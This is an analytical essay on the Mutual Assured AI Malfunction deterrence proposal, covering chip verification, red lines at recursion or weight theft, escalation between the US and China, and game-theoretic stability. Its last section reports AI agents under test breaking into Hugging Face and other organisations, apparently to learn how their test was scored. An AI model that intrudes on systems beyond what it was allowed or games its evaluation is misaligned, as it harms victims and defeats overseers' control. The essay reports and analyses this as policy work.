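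MIRI sees one way around this problem, which is for a state to threaten targets that have no clear connection to dangerous AI. The state could carry out that threat without knowing what its rival's AI projects are doing. But this seems unprecedented to MIRI, which also thinks that states would have reason to resist the blackmail and that nobody could trust inspections gained by coercion unless they were scrutinized very closely.

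Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Arnold that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any superintelligence race more dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is true, since even a government that had never heard of the proposal might attack on a false alarm. But under the proposal, states would prepare sabotage in advance, which makes a false alarm easier to act on. Its supporters therefore need to show that it improves visibility enough to offset this added risk.

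Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction think governments won't rush to set up inspections without a strong cause, but that the fear of sabotage could give them one. States could start with what their spies can find out and move later to agreed checks, which would let them enforce stricter limits.

This partly breaks the circle, because a state needs less evidence to demand an inspection than to order an attack. An alarm that is right 30 per cent of the time is a good enough reason to ask to see inside a data centre, though a poor reason to wreck it. The project's response also provides evidence. Suppose that 80 per cent of the dangerous projects that set off alarms refuse inspection, but only 10 per cent of the harmless ones do. With the same 30 per cent alarm, 77 per cent of the projects that refuse would be dangerous, and a threat against them would be much easier to believe.

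Theft weakens this argument. A developer with nothing to hide may still refuse inspection if it thinks the inspectors want to copy its model, a reasonable fear if they come from a rival that has stolen weights before. If half of the harmless projects refused, only 40 per cent of refusals would come from dangerous ones. The circle is therefore hardest to break between states that steal from each other, unless inspectors can check a project without being able to take anything.

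### What verification could check

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe inspections that would check that a state's declared AI chips are doing the work it says they are, and that it has no undeclared chips doing something else. They think states could eventually check both while protecting each other's models, data and code, but in 2025 many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested against determined cheating.

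The location of chips is the easiest thing to check. Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that nobody removes them. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if governments allowed it. Inspectors could also verify the rough location of newer chips remotely, by timing how quickly they respond to signals from servers around the world. This would not work if someone had extracted the secret key that a chip uses to identify itself. Both methods require a fairly complete list of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think many of the others could be traced, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for.

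Location checks would not reveal a stolen model, because they don't show what a chip is running. Some other proposals would, by design, still allow a thief to run one. Scher and Thiergart, for example, favor limiting how much data can flow in and out of groups of chips. This would make it inefficient to train a model across many groups but would still let each group answer users' questions, including with a stolen model.

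Confidential inspection lets inspectors examine what happens inside the chips without getting a copy of the model. In one version, both states approve a testing program, which runs in a sealed part of the chip and reports only the result. The chip can also compute a fingerprint of the weights to show that the tested model is the one in daily use. Scher and Thiergart also imagine a jointly built AI inspector that would run experiments on a model and reveal only its conclusions. They warned in 2024 that existing chips might not be secure enough against a powerful state. If these methods worked, a rival could learn much of what it would learn by stealing a model for testing, which might remove one of the better excuses for theft.

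Checks on a model's origin could also expose a thief. Baker and colleagues want states to be able to verify that each declared model came from the training its developer describes. A thief could not easily produce convincing records of a training run it never carried out, so inspectors could notice that the model's claimed history was missing or false even if they didn't recognise the model. These checks are the most promising technical way to catch a stolen model in use, but they only work on chips that inspectors can monitor, and a thief would presumably run its copy elsewhere.

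Scher and Thiergart explain that monitoring how people use a model is difficult because inspectors must know about every running copy. The approach they find most promising is to keep the weights in a few closely watched data centres, with security strong enough to stop even the owner's staff from removing them. Strong protection of weights, they write, "may be the only chance to monitor inference" (the running of a trained model). A government that wants to verify what others do with frontier models therefore has to care about the security of its rivals' weights as well as its own, since one theft from any of them would create a copy outside the monitoring system.

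After a theft, states would have to depend mainly on people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways of checking for forbidden research and treats covert projects as a separate group. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends tracking money and purchases and inspecting suspicious sites, since finding one site can expose a larger operation, but concedes that no single method would defeat a determined state. Baker and colleagues add whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, which need no new technology. These methods could uncover a stolen model wherever it was running, but they work better when more people know about it. Training a frontier model takes a large workforce, any of whom might talk, whereas a few dozen loyal officials might be enough to run a copy.

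## Where a red line could be drawn

Even perfect intelligence about a rival's AI projects is of little use to a state that has not decided what it would respond to. MIRI builds its critique of the proposal on seven conditions for successful deterrence, which draw on Michael Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence* among other works:

1. The rival can't take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
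2. The deterring state can monitor the line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. Its capability to carry out the threat is credible.
5. Its will to do so is credible.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the rival stands to gain.
7. The rival responds to costs and benefits.

The first three concern red lines, and MIRI thinks the proposal's main weakness is that it lacks red lines that meet them. One of MIRI's examples, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, meets all three fairly well. China couldn't seize the island by force without a large attack, the world would see it, and everybody understands that this is the line, even though the United States is deliberately vague about how it would respond.

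### An intelligence recursion as the line

Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction mainly propose drawing the red line at an intelligence recursion, in which AI research runs without humans. Hendrycks has described the line as thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, which he calls the most credible path to superintelligence.

Although recursion is the most credible path to a dangerous lead, a state might also gain one more slowly, with people still directing the research. A thief could also copy a model produced by someone else's recursion. It could then hold the most dangerous model in the world without having crossed a red line drawn at running a recursion. That would matter less if the line had already stopped the model's owner from running one.

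MIRI objects that a state waiting for a recursion would be reacting as late as possible. Companies already use AI to write software with little supervision, and few people would call that a reason for sabotage. If much the same system could soon design a cyberweapon to disable a nuclear arsenal, there would be very little time between acceptable use and decisive advantage. Rivals would have to notice the change, agree on what it meant and act within that time. Abecassis thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks.

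MIRI concludes that a line drawn earlier, at the capabilities that make a recursion possible, would have to cover frontier development very broadly. AI models tend to improve at many things together, and a model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research. Such a broad line would conflict with the proponents' hope that states can keep most of the benefits of AI while deterring only the dangerous projects.

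The other main objection is that a recursion may have no clear beginning. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem", after the tactic of taking something in slices too thin for any one of them to justify a fight. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but if the United States moves gradually towards superintelligence, China has no obvious moment to object.

Recent statements by developers make this objection look stronger than it did in 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, though people still supervised the work. The same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few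 days. OpenAI's staff still set the research priorities, and Help Net Security reported that over half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

Neither company was describing a recursion. But if China had drawn a line at AI leading a quarter of a company's research, Anthropic would have crossed it by August. Anthropic defined that measure itself and used its own models to score it, and OpenAI also relied on its own measurements. Such figures can indicate the direction of change, but they would be a poor basis for an attack. A company that expected sabotage at a particular percentage could stop publishing the number, or count a researcher's quick approval as human leadership. The phrase "fully autonomous" is clear, but a developer can avoid meeting that description by keeping a few people involved.

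### Whether a vague line can deter

Hendrycks and Khoja answer the objection about time by saying that in most projections a recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence. If spies took two months to notice a recursion, and their government took two more to check the evidence and decide, a six-month recursion would leave two months for sabotage. A three-week recursion would end before they noticed it. Nobody has yet run a recursion, so the projections are informed guesses, and a government can't know beforehand how long one would take. Hendrycks and Khoja partly concede this, saying that if a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence to serve as a line, the inspections they recommend could help states commit to earlier lines with wider margins.

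They respond to the problem of gradual advance by arguing that a line needn't be precise. They accept that a threat to attack at "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a term with many competing definitions) would be too vague to influence anyone. But they think a rival unsure exactly what would provoke sabotage may keep well away from anything that might, and that regular talks can make the line clearer over time.

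An example with invented numbers shows when a vague red line might work. Suppose a company is letting AI do a growing share of its research without people, and believes that China will attack at some share between 30 and 100 per cent, with every point equally likely. Going from 30 to 35 per cent carries about a 7 per cent risk of attack. If the company reaches 90 per cent without being attacked, the risk over the next five points is 50 per cent, so it has good reason to stop long before then.

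Now suppose the company starts out thinking there is an even chance that China is bluffing and has no line at all. Every step without an attack makes a bluff seem more likely. At 90 per cent, the company would be almost 88 per cent sure that China was bluffing, and would put the risk that the next step triggers an attack at about 6 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the first. A vague line can therefore deter a gradual advance if the rival is confident that the line exists, but it is much weaker if the rival doubts this. As Wildeford and Delaney point out, most governments still see AI training as normal and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable.

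Hendrycks and Khoja's main evidence for ambiguity comes from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be. Nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold.

The analogy supports a narrower claim than theirs. The absence of an attack on the grid is weak evidence of deterrence, since a state at peace with the United States has little to gain from a blackout anyway, whereas superintelligence might offer dominance over everyone. A blackout is also easier to detect. The United States has been vague about how large an attack would have to be to provoke a response, but millions of people would notice a large one immediately, while a rival might be unsure for months whether a recursion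 had begun. Finally, the grid is protected by the threat of nuclear retaliation. A state may keep its distance from an uncertain line if crossing it could be ruinous, but take more chances if the likely penalty is a delayed training run.

The same vague threat also protects the targets of sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review, which raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, as a reason for China to hesitate before attacking an American AI project. Hendrycks has suggested stopping data centres by disabling the power plants beside them. If ambiguity keeps China from attacking American power plants, it would also discourage this kind of sabotage.

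Hendrycks and Khoja also compare red lines to legal standards such as "reasonable", which constrain people without defining exactly what they may do. Such standards work largely because courts settle disputed cases and later rulings can follow earlier ones. States have no such court for AI, but long-running talks could partly substitute for one if governments discussed particular developments and said how they would have reacted to each.

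### Lines tied to theft

A red line tied to theft would avoid some of the gradualness, because copying a file is a discrete act. Neither MIRI nor Hendrycks and Khoja propose one, but the seven conditions also apply to it. A state could threaten to respond if someone steals the weights of a model above a stated capability, uses stolen weights for automated AI research, or passes them on or publishes them.

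A threat against stealing highly capable models is clear about what counts as theft, since the thief either has the weights or doesn't. It is less clear about which models count as highly capable, because a model can improve after the theft and a thief may have to test its copy to learn whether it has crossed the line. An owner could instead list the models it means to protect, but that would tell thieves which ones are worth taking. A threat covering any model the owner has not released would be simpler and reveal less.

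Monitoring is a bigger difficulty. The owner may never discover the theft, and even when it has identified a thief, as American prosecutors did with Linwei Ding, it may struggle to show that a government was behind the act. The threatened penalty must therefore be larger. If the owner has a one in five chance of discovering a theft and identifying the state responsible, the penalty has to harm that state more than five times as much as the model would benefit it. Trade sanctions are unlikely to do that much harm, and anything much heavier would look out of proportion to copying a file.

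States have also long tolerated espionage, and under the 2025 proposal governments need spies to tell whether a rival's project is dangerous. The red line would therefore have to allow spying on a project but forbid copying the model. American agencies would presumably want a copy of a Chinese model if China took the lead, so Washington might hesitate to declare such thefts intolerable. If it did declare them intolerable and then failed to respond to a known theft, rivals would have less reason to believe its other red lines.

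A theft line also mainly restrains the state that is behind. If China accepted one on its own, it would give up one of its better protections against American dominance and get nothing in return. It might accept a theft line combined with a recursion line, which mainly restrains the leader. The United States would promise not to start a recursion, and China would promise not to steal. That would be a fairer bargain, though the United States could hardly verify that China was keeping its promise.

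A threat to sabotage projects that use stolen weights for automated AI research is closer to the proposal's purpose, because it leaves ordinary espionage alone and applies to work that might become destabilizing. The owner would have much more reason to carry it out, and could target chips and power supplies. But it would still be unclear when a recursion had begun, and the owner would also have to show that the model was stolen. If it had a 60 per cent chance of recognising automated research and, independently, a 40 per cent chance of showing that the model was stolen, it would have only a 24 per cent chance of doing both.

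The theft itself adds little to the danger, since a recursion with a home-grown model could be just as harmful. It might make sabotage easier to justify to other governments, although the owner would be threatening a rival for doing what its own companies were doing with the same model. A rule against recursions by anyone seems easier to defend and no harder to monitor. A rule specific to stolen models makes sense only if it is stricter, for example if it forbids all AI research with stolen weights, including research that people direct. That would catch a thief earlier and avoid disputes over how autonomous the research was, but the owner would still have to find out what the thief was using the model for.

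Publishing stolen weights best fits the conditions for a red line. Everyone can see it, it happens at a definite moment, and the owner can compare the published file with its own. A threat to punish publication would not extend to espionage itself, and it would serve both superpowers' interest in keeping dangerous models from terrorists. A superpower usually has little to gain from publishing a model it has worked to steal, so even a moderate penalty might be enough to deter it. The main exception is a state so far behind that it would rather everyone had the model than let the owner keep its lead.

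The owner might still not know whose copy had leaked, particularly if several states had stolen the model or one of the owner's employees could have published it. A secret transfer to an ally or an armed group would be much harder to detect than publication, and the owner might discover it only when someone used the model. Sabotage can't recall a published file, so the owner could threaten it only as punishment, which would not deter an insider acting alone. The owner could hold a government responsible for any leak from its copy, intended or not, provided the government believed the owner knew about the theft.

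A red line drawn at the publication of a stolen model therefore looks both workable against states and useful as an addition to nonproliferation. But it would do nothing to stop a race, because a thief could keep its copy private and use it to begin a recursion.

### Earlier lines at chips and data centres

MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or at the concentration of computing power that frontier AI requires. It wants to prevent advanced AI altogether and accepts that this would delay some of the technology's benefits. The 2025 proposal would instead let states develop advanced AI while threatening the most dangerous projects.

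Such lines do well on the first three conditions. Training a frontier model by present methods takes a great many advanced chips. Factories and large data centres are easier to watch than research, and a government can state a limit as a number of chips or megawatts. There would also be far more time between crossing the line and gaining a decisive advantage.

The difficulty with limits on chips and data centres is the will to enforce them. A chip factory also supplies hospitals, banks and weather forecasters, so attacking one is harder to justify than attacking a project that uses AI to develop better AI autonomously. The United States and China already have very large data centres, and a limit low enough to prevent superintelligence might require them to close some. China would probably reject a freeze at present levels, because it would preserve the United States' big advantage in computing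 power. MIRI itself asks why states don't already make threats or carry out sabotage to stop AI progress, beyond imposing export controls. One likely reason is that their leaders don't yet fear superintelligence enough, and they would enforce a line this early only if they feared it well before it was close.

A limit on chips would restrict how much a thief could do with a stolen model, but it would not stop the thief from using one. If a copy needs 64 advanced chips, which Scher and Thiergart give as a high requirement, a site limited to 10,000 chips could run about 156 copies. Hendrycks's example of 100,000 AI researchers would need 6.4 million chips. These figures are rough because the chips that run one copy can often work on many tasks at once. Still, a recursion would need far more chips than a terrorist group that wants advice from a single copy, so a chip limit is much more useful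 against the recursion.

Such a limit on training might also make theft more tempting. If no state could train better models, the existing ones would be harder to replace, and a state without one could catch up only by stealing it. But the stolen copy would no longer go out of date, because the owner couldn't train a successor either. The thief would therefore have less reason to rush to use it, and the two states might end up roughly equal. This is one of the few arrangements in which theft between superpowers could be fairly harmless, as long as nobody else got the weights.

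American export controls already restrict chip sales to China, though no threat of sabotage backs them. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He also said that China was ordering few of them while it tried to build its own chip industry, where it was "probably many years behind". If he is right, a Chinese thief would be short of chips for some time, but he was defending his government's policy. The low orders also suggest a limit to export controls, because the United States can't withhold chips that China makes itself. A red line on production would cover those chips too, which is presumably why China would resist it.

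### What the United States and China have discussed

In September 2026 the United States and China discussed AI during trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) describes this as the first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism. After President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The American one refers to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general, so the title doesn't mean that the talks are about AI vastly better than humans.

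The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

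None of these public accounts mentions an understanding on sabotage, model theft or automated AI research. The reported agreement on military decisions restricts how states use AI, and a company could run a recursion without any military operation. Xi's remark about human control is closer to a red line, because a Chinese diplomat could cite it when objecting to an American recursion, but it includes no threshold or threatened response.

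Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that, according to Bessent, the two countries had launched a new dialogue on AI. Its next round was due in November. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in Caixin, proposed that the two countries next discuss developers' duties before they release a system. Rules about release would help against misuse by the public, but they could miss the models that companies keep for their own research, which are the ones most likely to begin a recursion.

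Even the incident channel needs a threshold for what to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo suggests that governments might notify each other when an autonomous AI agent gains unauthorised access to systems in either country. Each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson includes unexpected behaviour during AI research, which could eventually bring the channel closer to covering recursion.

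The experts were describing what the channel might cover, and Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. The channel is poorly suited to deliberate theft, because a government won't notify its rival of a theft it ordered. It would work better if stolen weights appeared online, because both governments would want to know quickly which model it was and what it could do, and neither would have to admit to having taken it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

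## How theft and sabotage could escalate

An escalation ladder is meant to keep a crisis small. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to clarify theirs partly so that a government doesn't misread a rival's attack on its AI project. But their example ladder puts theft of weights on the same rung as covert sabotage, which could itself cause a misreading. An American government that discovered a Chinese theft could cite that ladder to call tampering with a Chinese training run a response in kind. Chinese officials who regard theft as espionage would think the United States had answered ordinary spying with an attack.

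If the escalation ladder put theft one rung below tampering, American officials would at least know that tampering was an escalation, and would have to decide whether to go that far.

### From a discovered theft to an open attack

In one scenario, an American AI company finds that someone copied an unreleased model six weeks ago. Intelligence agencies tell the president that China probably did it. The agencies don't know whether the intruder altered anything or what China is doing with the copy. Chinese officials know that their people altered nothing, but they can't say so without admitting the theft. They may not realise the company has found out until they lose their access.

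Escalation is easiest to stop at this point. If the company compares its model with a trusted backup and finds no changes, the president can treat the theft as espionage and respond with prosecutions or sanctions, as the United States did after Linwei Ding's theft from Google. China could tolerate either response because it would still have the model.

Suppose the president instead orders covert tampering at the Chinese laboratory that is training a successor from the stolen weights. The engineers there see only a training run that keeps going wrong, and may spend weeks looking for a bug. When they find the planted code, they know that someone attacked them but not, as the Americans do, that the operation is limited to one laboratory. For all they know, the same intruders have also reached a power company or a military network. Access gained for spying can also look much like access gained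 for destruction.

Both governments can still back down fairly easily, because the public doesn't know what happened and Chinese leaders can accept the loss without looking weak. The United States could tell Beijing privately what it had done and that it had finished. But the Chinese would then know what to remove, and American officials who had spent years getting that access might well object.

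China may prefer to corrupt the American company's next training run. The two governments would then disagree about whether they were even. The Americans would count the theft and the sabotage as two Chinese attacks against one of their own. The Chinese would regard the theft as spying and their sabotage as a reply to an American attack, so they would count one attack each. The Americans would also have to consider the more frightening possibility that China was slowing the company down in order to overtake it with the stolen model. To end the exchange at this point, the governments would have to agree to stop without agreeing on what had happened, and neither could easily prove that it had removed its tools from the other's systems.

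If the Americans think they still need to retaliate against China, they may disable the power plant beside a large Chinese data centre. Everybody would then know about the attack and could guess who did it, which would clear up much of the confusion. Both governments might welcome an offer to stop in exchange for inspections. But Chinese leaders would also have to consider how their public and armed forces would react if they did nothing, particularly if the blackout reached homes or a hospital. Further escalation would involve missiles and blockades.

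In this story, the United States tampers, China tampers back, and the United States attacks openly. If each of these three decisions to escalate had a 30 per cent chance, a discovered theft would lead to an open attack less than 3 per cent of the time. Over ten discovered thefts, the chance of at least one open attack would be about 24 per cent. If better communication cut the chance of each decision to 20 per cent, the chance over ten thefts would fall to about 8 per cent. Real decisions aren't independent, since a government that has hit back once may find it easier to do so again, but modest improvements at every step could still make a large difference.

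### Whether states can deter sabotage

Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might hold back from sabotage because they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. They cite the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of American nuclear policy, as evidence that a cyberattack could bring a nuclear response.

Wildeford and Delaney's reading is a reasonable inference, but the review's wording is a little less definite. In a passage quoted by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, the Pentagon wrote that the extreme circumstances in which it would consider nuclear weapons "could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". It listed attacks on civilian populations, infrastructure, nuclear forces and warning systems. The passage does not mention cyberattacks, but the list was explicitly incomplete, and a cyberattack on infrastructure could qualify.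 *US May Consider Nuclear Response to 'Extreme' Non-Nuclear Attack* (2018) reports that John Rood, then the Pentagon's policy chief, declined to speculate when reporters asked about a massive cyberattack.

The policy still stands. Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* notes that the 2022 review also allowed for nuclear use against non-nuclear strategic attacks. Elbridge Colby, who now holds Rood's old post, told senators in March 2026 that he planned no formal review and thought the first Trump administration's declaratory policy "very good" (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*). In August Admiral Richard Correll, head of US Strategic Command, told reporters that the policy had not changed (Breaking Defense, 2026). Colby also wants more "rational nuclear options", meaning smaller weapons for limited use, which might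 make a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack slightly more credible, although he was talking about regional wars.

A failed training run is hard to see as a strategic attack, but a citywide blackout could more plausibly count as one. The nuclear threat therefore protects American projects mainly against the upper half of the escalation ladder. Past cyberattacks fit this view. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) finds that publicly known operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations. He thinks AI could change this, mainly by easing the shortage of expert hackers. Governments may then find it harder to dismiss an intrusion.

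In the earlier example of China's threat, even a small risk of nuclear war could deter sabotage. Before any theft, sabotage prevented an average loss of 30 but led to a loss of 20 from retaliation. If China's leaders count nuclear war as a loss of 1,000, a 1 per cent chance of it adds an average loss of 10, which cancels the net benefit of sabotage. But if they expect an American superintelligence to be as bad as nuclear war, sabotage prevents an average loss of 300, and they should accept up to a 28 per cent chance of nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney's objection is therefore strong if leaders are moderately worried about superintelligence, but much weaker if they fear it as much as nuclear war.

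If nuclear weapons deter the most violent sabotage but not the theft of an AI model, states have more reason to compete through theft and covert tampering. Nuclear strategists call this the stability-instability paradox, in which two sides may feel freer to fight in smaller ways when both are confident that neither will start a nuclear war. How reassuring this is depends on how reliably governments can keep smaller conflicts from escalating.

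### Striking too early

About a week after the proposal appeared, three RAND researchers published a critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). They warned that states might attack prematurely because of poor intelligence about a rival's progress. Mazarr has since restated their case, quoting their prediction of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other with near paranoia.

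MAIM puts more pressure on states to strike first than nuclear deterrence does. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the Cold War never became a direct war because each side could still retaliate after being hit, so neither had to strike first. Under MAIM, a state that waits too long may lose its chance, because a rival that reached superintelligence might be able to block any attack. A state that means to stop its rival therefore has to act before then, when the evidence is weaker. The political scientist Sarah Kreps similarly argues in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that ambiguity in the period before AI reaches human level makes miscalculation more likely.

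A thief with a recent copy can wait for better evidence before acting, because it has less to lose if the owner succeeds. But the owner has just learned that the thief is much closer than it thought, and may feel that it has to act quickly.

Mazarr also thinks the threat isn't credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. That is a good argument against trying to halt an entire AI industry, but it matters less if a saboteur only needs to interrupt one recursion at one or two sites, which is closer to what the proponents have in mind.

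Hendrycks and Khoja reply, as they did to Arnold, that the race itself creates the danger. They add that without agreed steps, frightened states would attack anyway, in a less orderly way. Whether they are right depends on what governments would do if nobody promoted the doctrine. Mazarr reports that most accounts of official thinking in China describe a gradual competition, with no approaching moment of defeat. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through a thousand small steps, none of which would justify a war. If he is right, preparing for preventive sabotage could heighten a fear that is currently mild. If a recursion can produce a sudden lead, as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, governments that had never discussed escalation would have to improvise under great pressure. Mazarr seems right about 2026, but he concedes that a single profound threshold could change the situation.

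Hendrycks and Khoja also expect graduated sabotage to warn a rival state, and to reveal its intentions if it responds by hardening its project and continuing. In the story above, though, the engineers mistook the warning for a bug. A saboteur that wants its rival to understand the warning has to explain it, and so gives up deniability. Theft also makes the rival's response more difficult to interpret, because a company that has just had a model stolen will tighten its security whatever its government intends.

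Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description fits the bid for total dominance, which sabotage merely resists. A threat can be both coercive and justified. The harder problem is that states may disagree about what counts as a bid for dominance, since each can say it is racing only because the other is. After a theft, the owner will call it the first act of aggression, and the thief will say it was restoring the balance. Neither claim is absurd, so I don't expect the argument about self-defence to calm anybody in a crisis.

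Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and that they make their AI systems and wider societies resilient enough to survive an attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience, whatever course the race takes. Mazarr admits that there is too little trust for promises to be enough on their own. The two governments would also need to settle whether copying a model breaks a promise not to attack.

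### Whether restraint can be stable

Another objection comes from game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual assured destruction can make restraint an equilibrium, because a state that strikes first will be destroyed in return. According to this objection, MAIM can't do this, because sabotage may fail and, even if it works, only sets a project back, while the gain from superintelligence is enormous and perhaps infinite. Racing would then always be the better choice.

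Treating the prize as infinite has an implausible consequence: any chance of winning it would outweigh any finite loss, so even the threat of nuclear war could not deter such a state. If the race might also end in human extinction, which could just as easily count as an infinite loss, the calculation has no meaningful answer. The conclusion is also slightly confused, because if racing is always the better choice, both states racing is a Nash equilibrium, a stable but bad outcome.

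With finite numbers the answer depends on how well sabotage works. Let a successful race bring a gain of 100, and let a sabotaged one bring a loss of 50, the cost of the project. If s is the chance that sabotage works, the expected result of racing is

100 × (1 − s) − 50 × s = 100 − 150s

A state that has not started loses nothing by staying out, so it will do so if s is above two-thirds. A state that has already spent the money loses 50 if it gives up, the same as it would lose to sabotage, so it should carry on unless sabotage is certain. This is Rehman and colleagues' objection that a state loses its programme whether it stops or is sabotaged. The objection has considerable force because the United States and China have already spent a great deal.

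Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rivals can tie the worst threats to the riskiest methods. The state then has a third choice, which is to avoid a recursion and keep the rest of its programme. If that is worth 20, the state will hold back once s, the chance that sabotage succeeds, is above 53 per cent. A graded threat can therefore make restraint stable when an all-or-nothing threat can't, but the saboteur must still be fairly reliable. With the 30 per cent chance of success used earlier, the state's expected gain from racing is 55, so the saboteur would have to add a punishment of more than 35 to deter it.

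A stolen copy would lower the chance of sabotage needed to deter the owner. If it reduced the owner's gain from success to 40, a 23 per cent chance would be enough, provided the thief still cared enough to attempt sabotage.

RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) models the race more formally and compares it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other even though both would gain from cooperating. Cooperation becomes possible, however, if the risks of racing outweigh the advantage of being first. In the full report's model, governments' choices depend on how they perceive those risks and advantages, so evidence of the danger could change their behaviour even if nobody's ability to sabotage improved.

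*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the race as a series of interactions between the United States and China. Repetition generally makes cooperation easier because each state can punish the other's previous move. If a round of mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state, and breaking the agreement brings 30 once and nothing afterwards, restraint is the better choice as long as the state expects more than three rounds. But if breaking the agreement could bring a breakthrough worth 300 that would end the contest, the state would have to expect more than 30 rounds. The equilibrium objection is wrong as a general proof, but restraint becomes much harder to sustain when one side thinks the next move could end the contest.

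### When a weak state loses hope of stealing

Hendrycks and Khoja remark in passing that Russia might turn to preventive war if it could neither disrupt nor steal a frontier AI. Security measures that make theft harder would therefore also remove one of Russia's alternatives to war.

In a hypothetical example, Russia counts American dominance as a loss of 100, American dominance when Russia has a stolen copy of the model as a loss of 30, and a war that prevents American dominance as a loss of 70. With a 50 per cent chance of stealing the model, Russia expects to lose 65, so it prefers theft to war. If better American security cuts that chance to 20 per cent, Russia expects to lose 86, so it prefers war. Russia starts to prefer war when its chance of stealing the model falls below about 43 per cent.

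The result depends almost entirely on the figure for the loss Russia would expect from war. If Mazarr is right that even the United States and China could not hit enough targets without nuclear weapons, a conventional attack would probably fail, and Russia would then suffer both the war and the dominance. A nuclear attack would invite Russia's own destruction. If Russia's leaders put that loss at 1,000, no level of American security would make war attractive. Russia could also hope for help from China, or use the models that Chinese companies publish. The risk of war is therefore real but probably small, and it would be greatest if Russian leaders convinced themselves that a limited war would work. Mazarr notes that great powers that feared subjugation have sometimes started preventive wars.

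Leaving models poorly guarded for Russia's sake would be a mistake, because criminals and pariah states would benefit too. If developers improve security gradually, while nobody is close to superintelligence, a weak state has years to adjust and little reason to panic. A sudden lockdown just before a recursion would be much more alarming, particularly if the owner also shut out inspectors. An owner that wants to prevent theft late in a race should probably offer rivals an alternative, such as inspections or a share of the benefits.

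### Intrusions by AI agents

Events in 2026 weaken the escalation story's assumption that a government ordered each intrusion. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed American government websites.

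A victim could easily mistake such an intrusion for a state's. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not discover that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July. If the target had been a Chinese AI laboratory, its investigators would have had a week to study a skilled, coordinated attack from an American company's systems. An American official might have honestly denied any involvement because they did not know what had happened.

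A RAND exercise suggests that a government's response would depend heavily on whom it blamed. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. According to RAND's full account, they had to start giving advice before anyone could say who was responsible. The players were American and the crisis was invented, but Chinese officials would face the same choice with less information about American companies.

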